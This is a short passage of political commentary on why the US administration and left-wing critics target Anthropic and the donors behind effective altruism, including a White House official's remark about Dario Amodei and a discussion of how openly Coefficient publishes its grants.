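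The administration might also have singled out Anthropic without any of this. The company had quarrelled with the government earlier in the year and was about to become one of the most valuable in the world. One White House official told Curi and Caputo that officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because "Dario's a little too weird". Curi and Caputo also report that Trump's allies considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics. A professor who gave the same warnings would have been harder to use as a foil, without a share price or election donations.

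Democrats and left-wing writers have their own reasons to attack the donors. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The White House memo portrays the movement as a cultish fringe group that most Americans would find alien. These criticisms have little in common, but both are easier to make against a movement funded by a very small number of rich people. Coefficient would be harder to attack if it published less about its grants, but Weiss-Blatt would then have a better case than she had in 2023.
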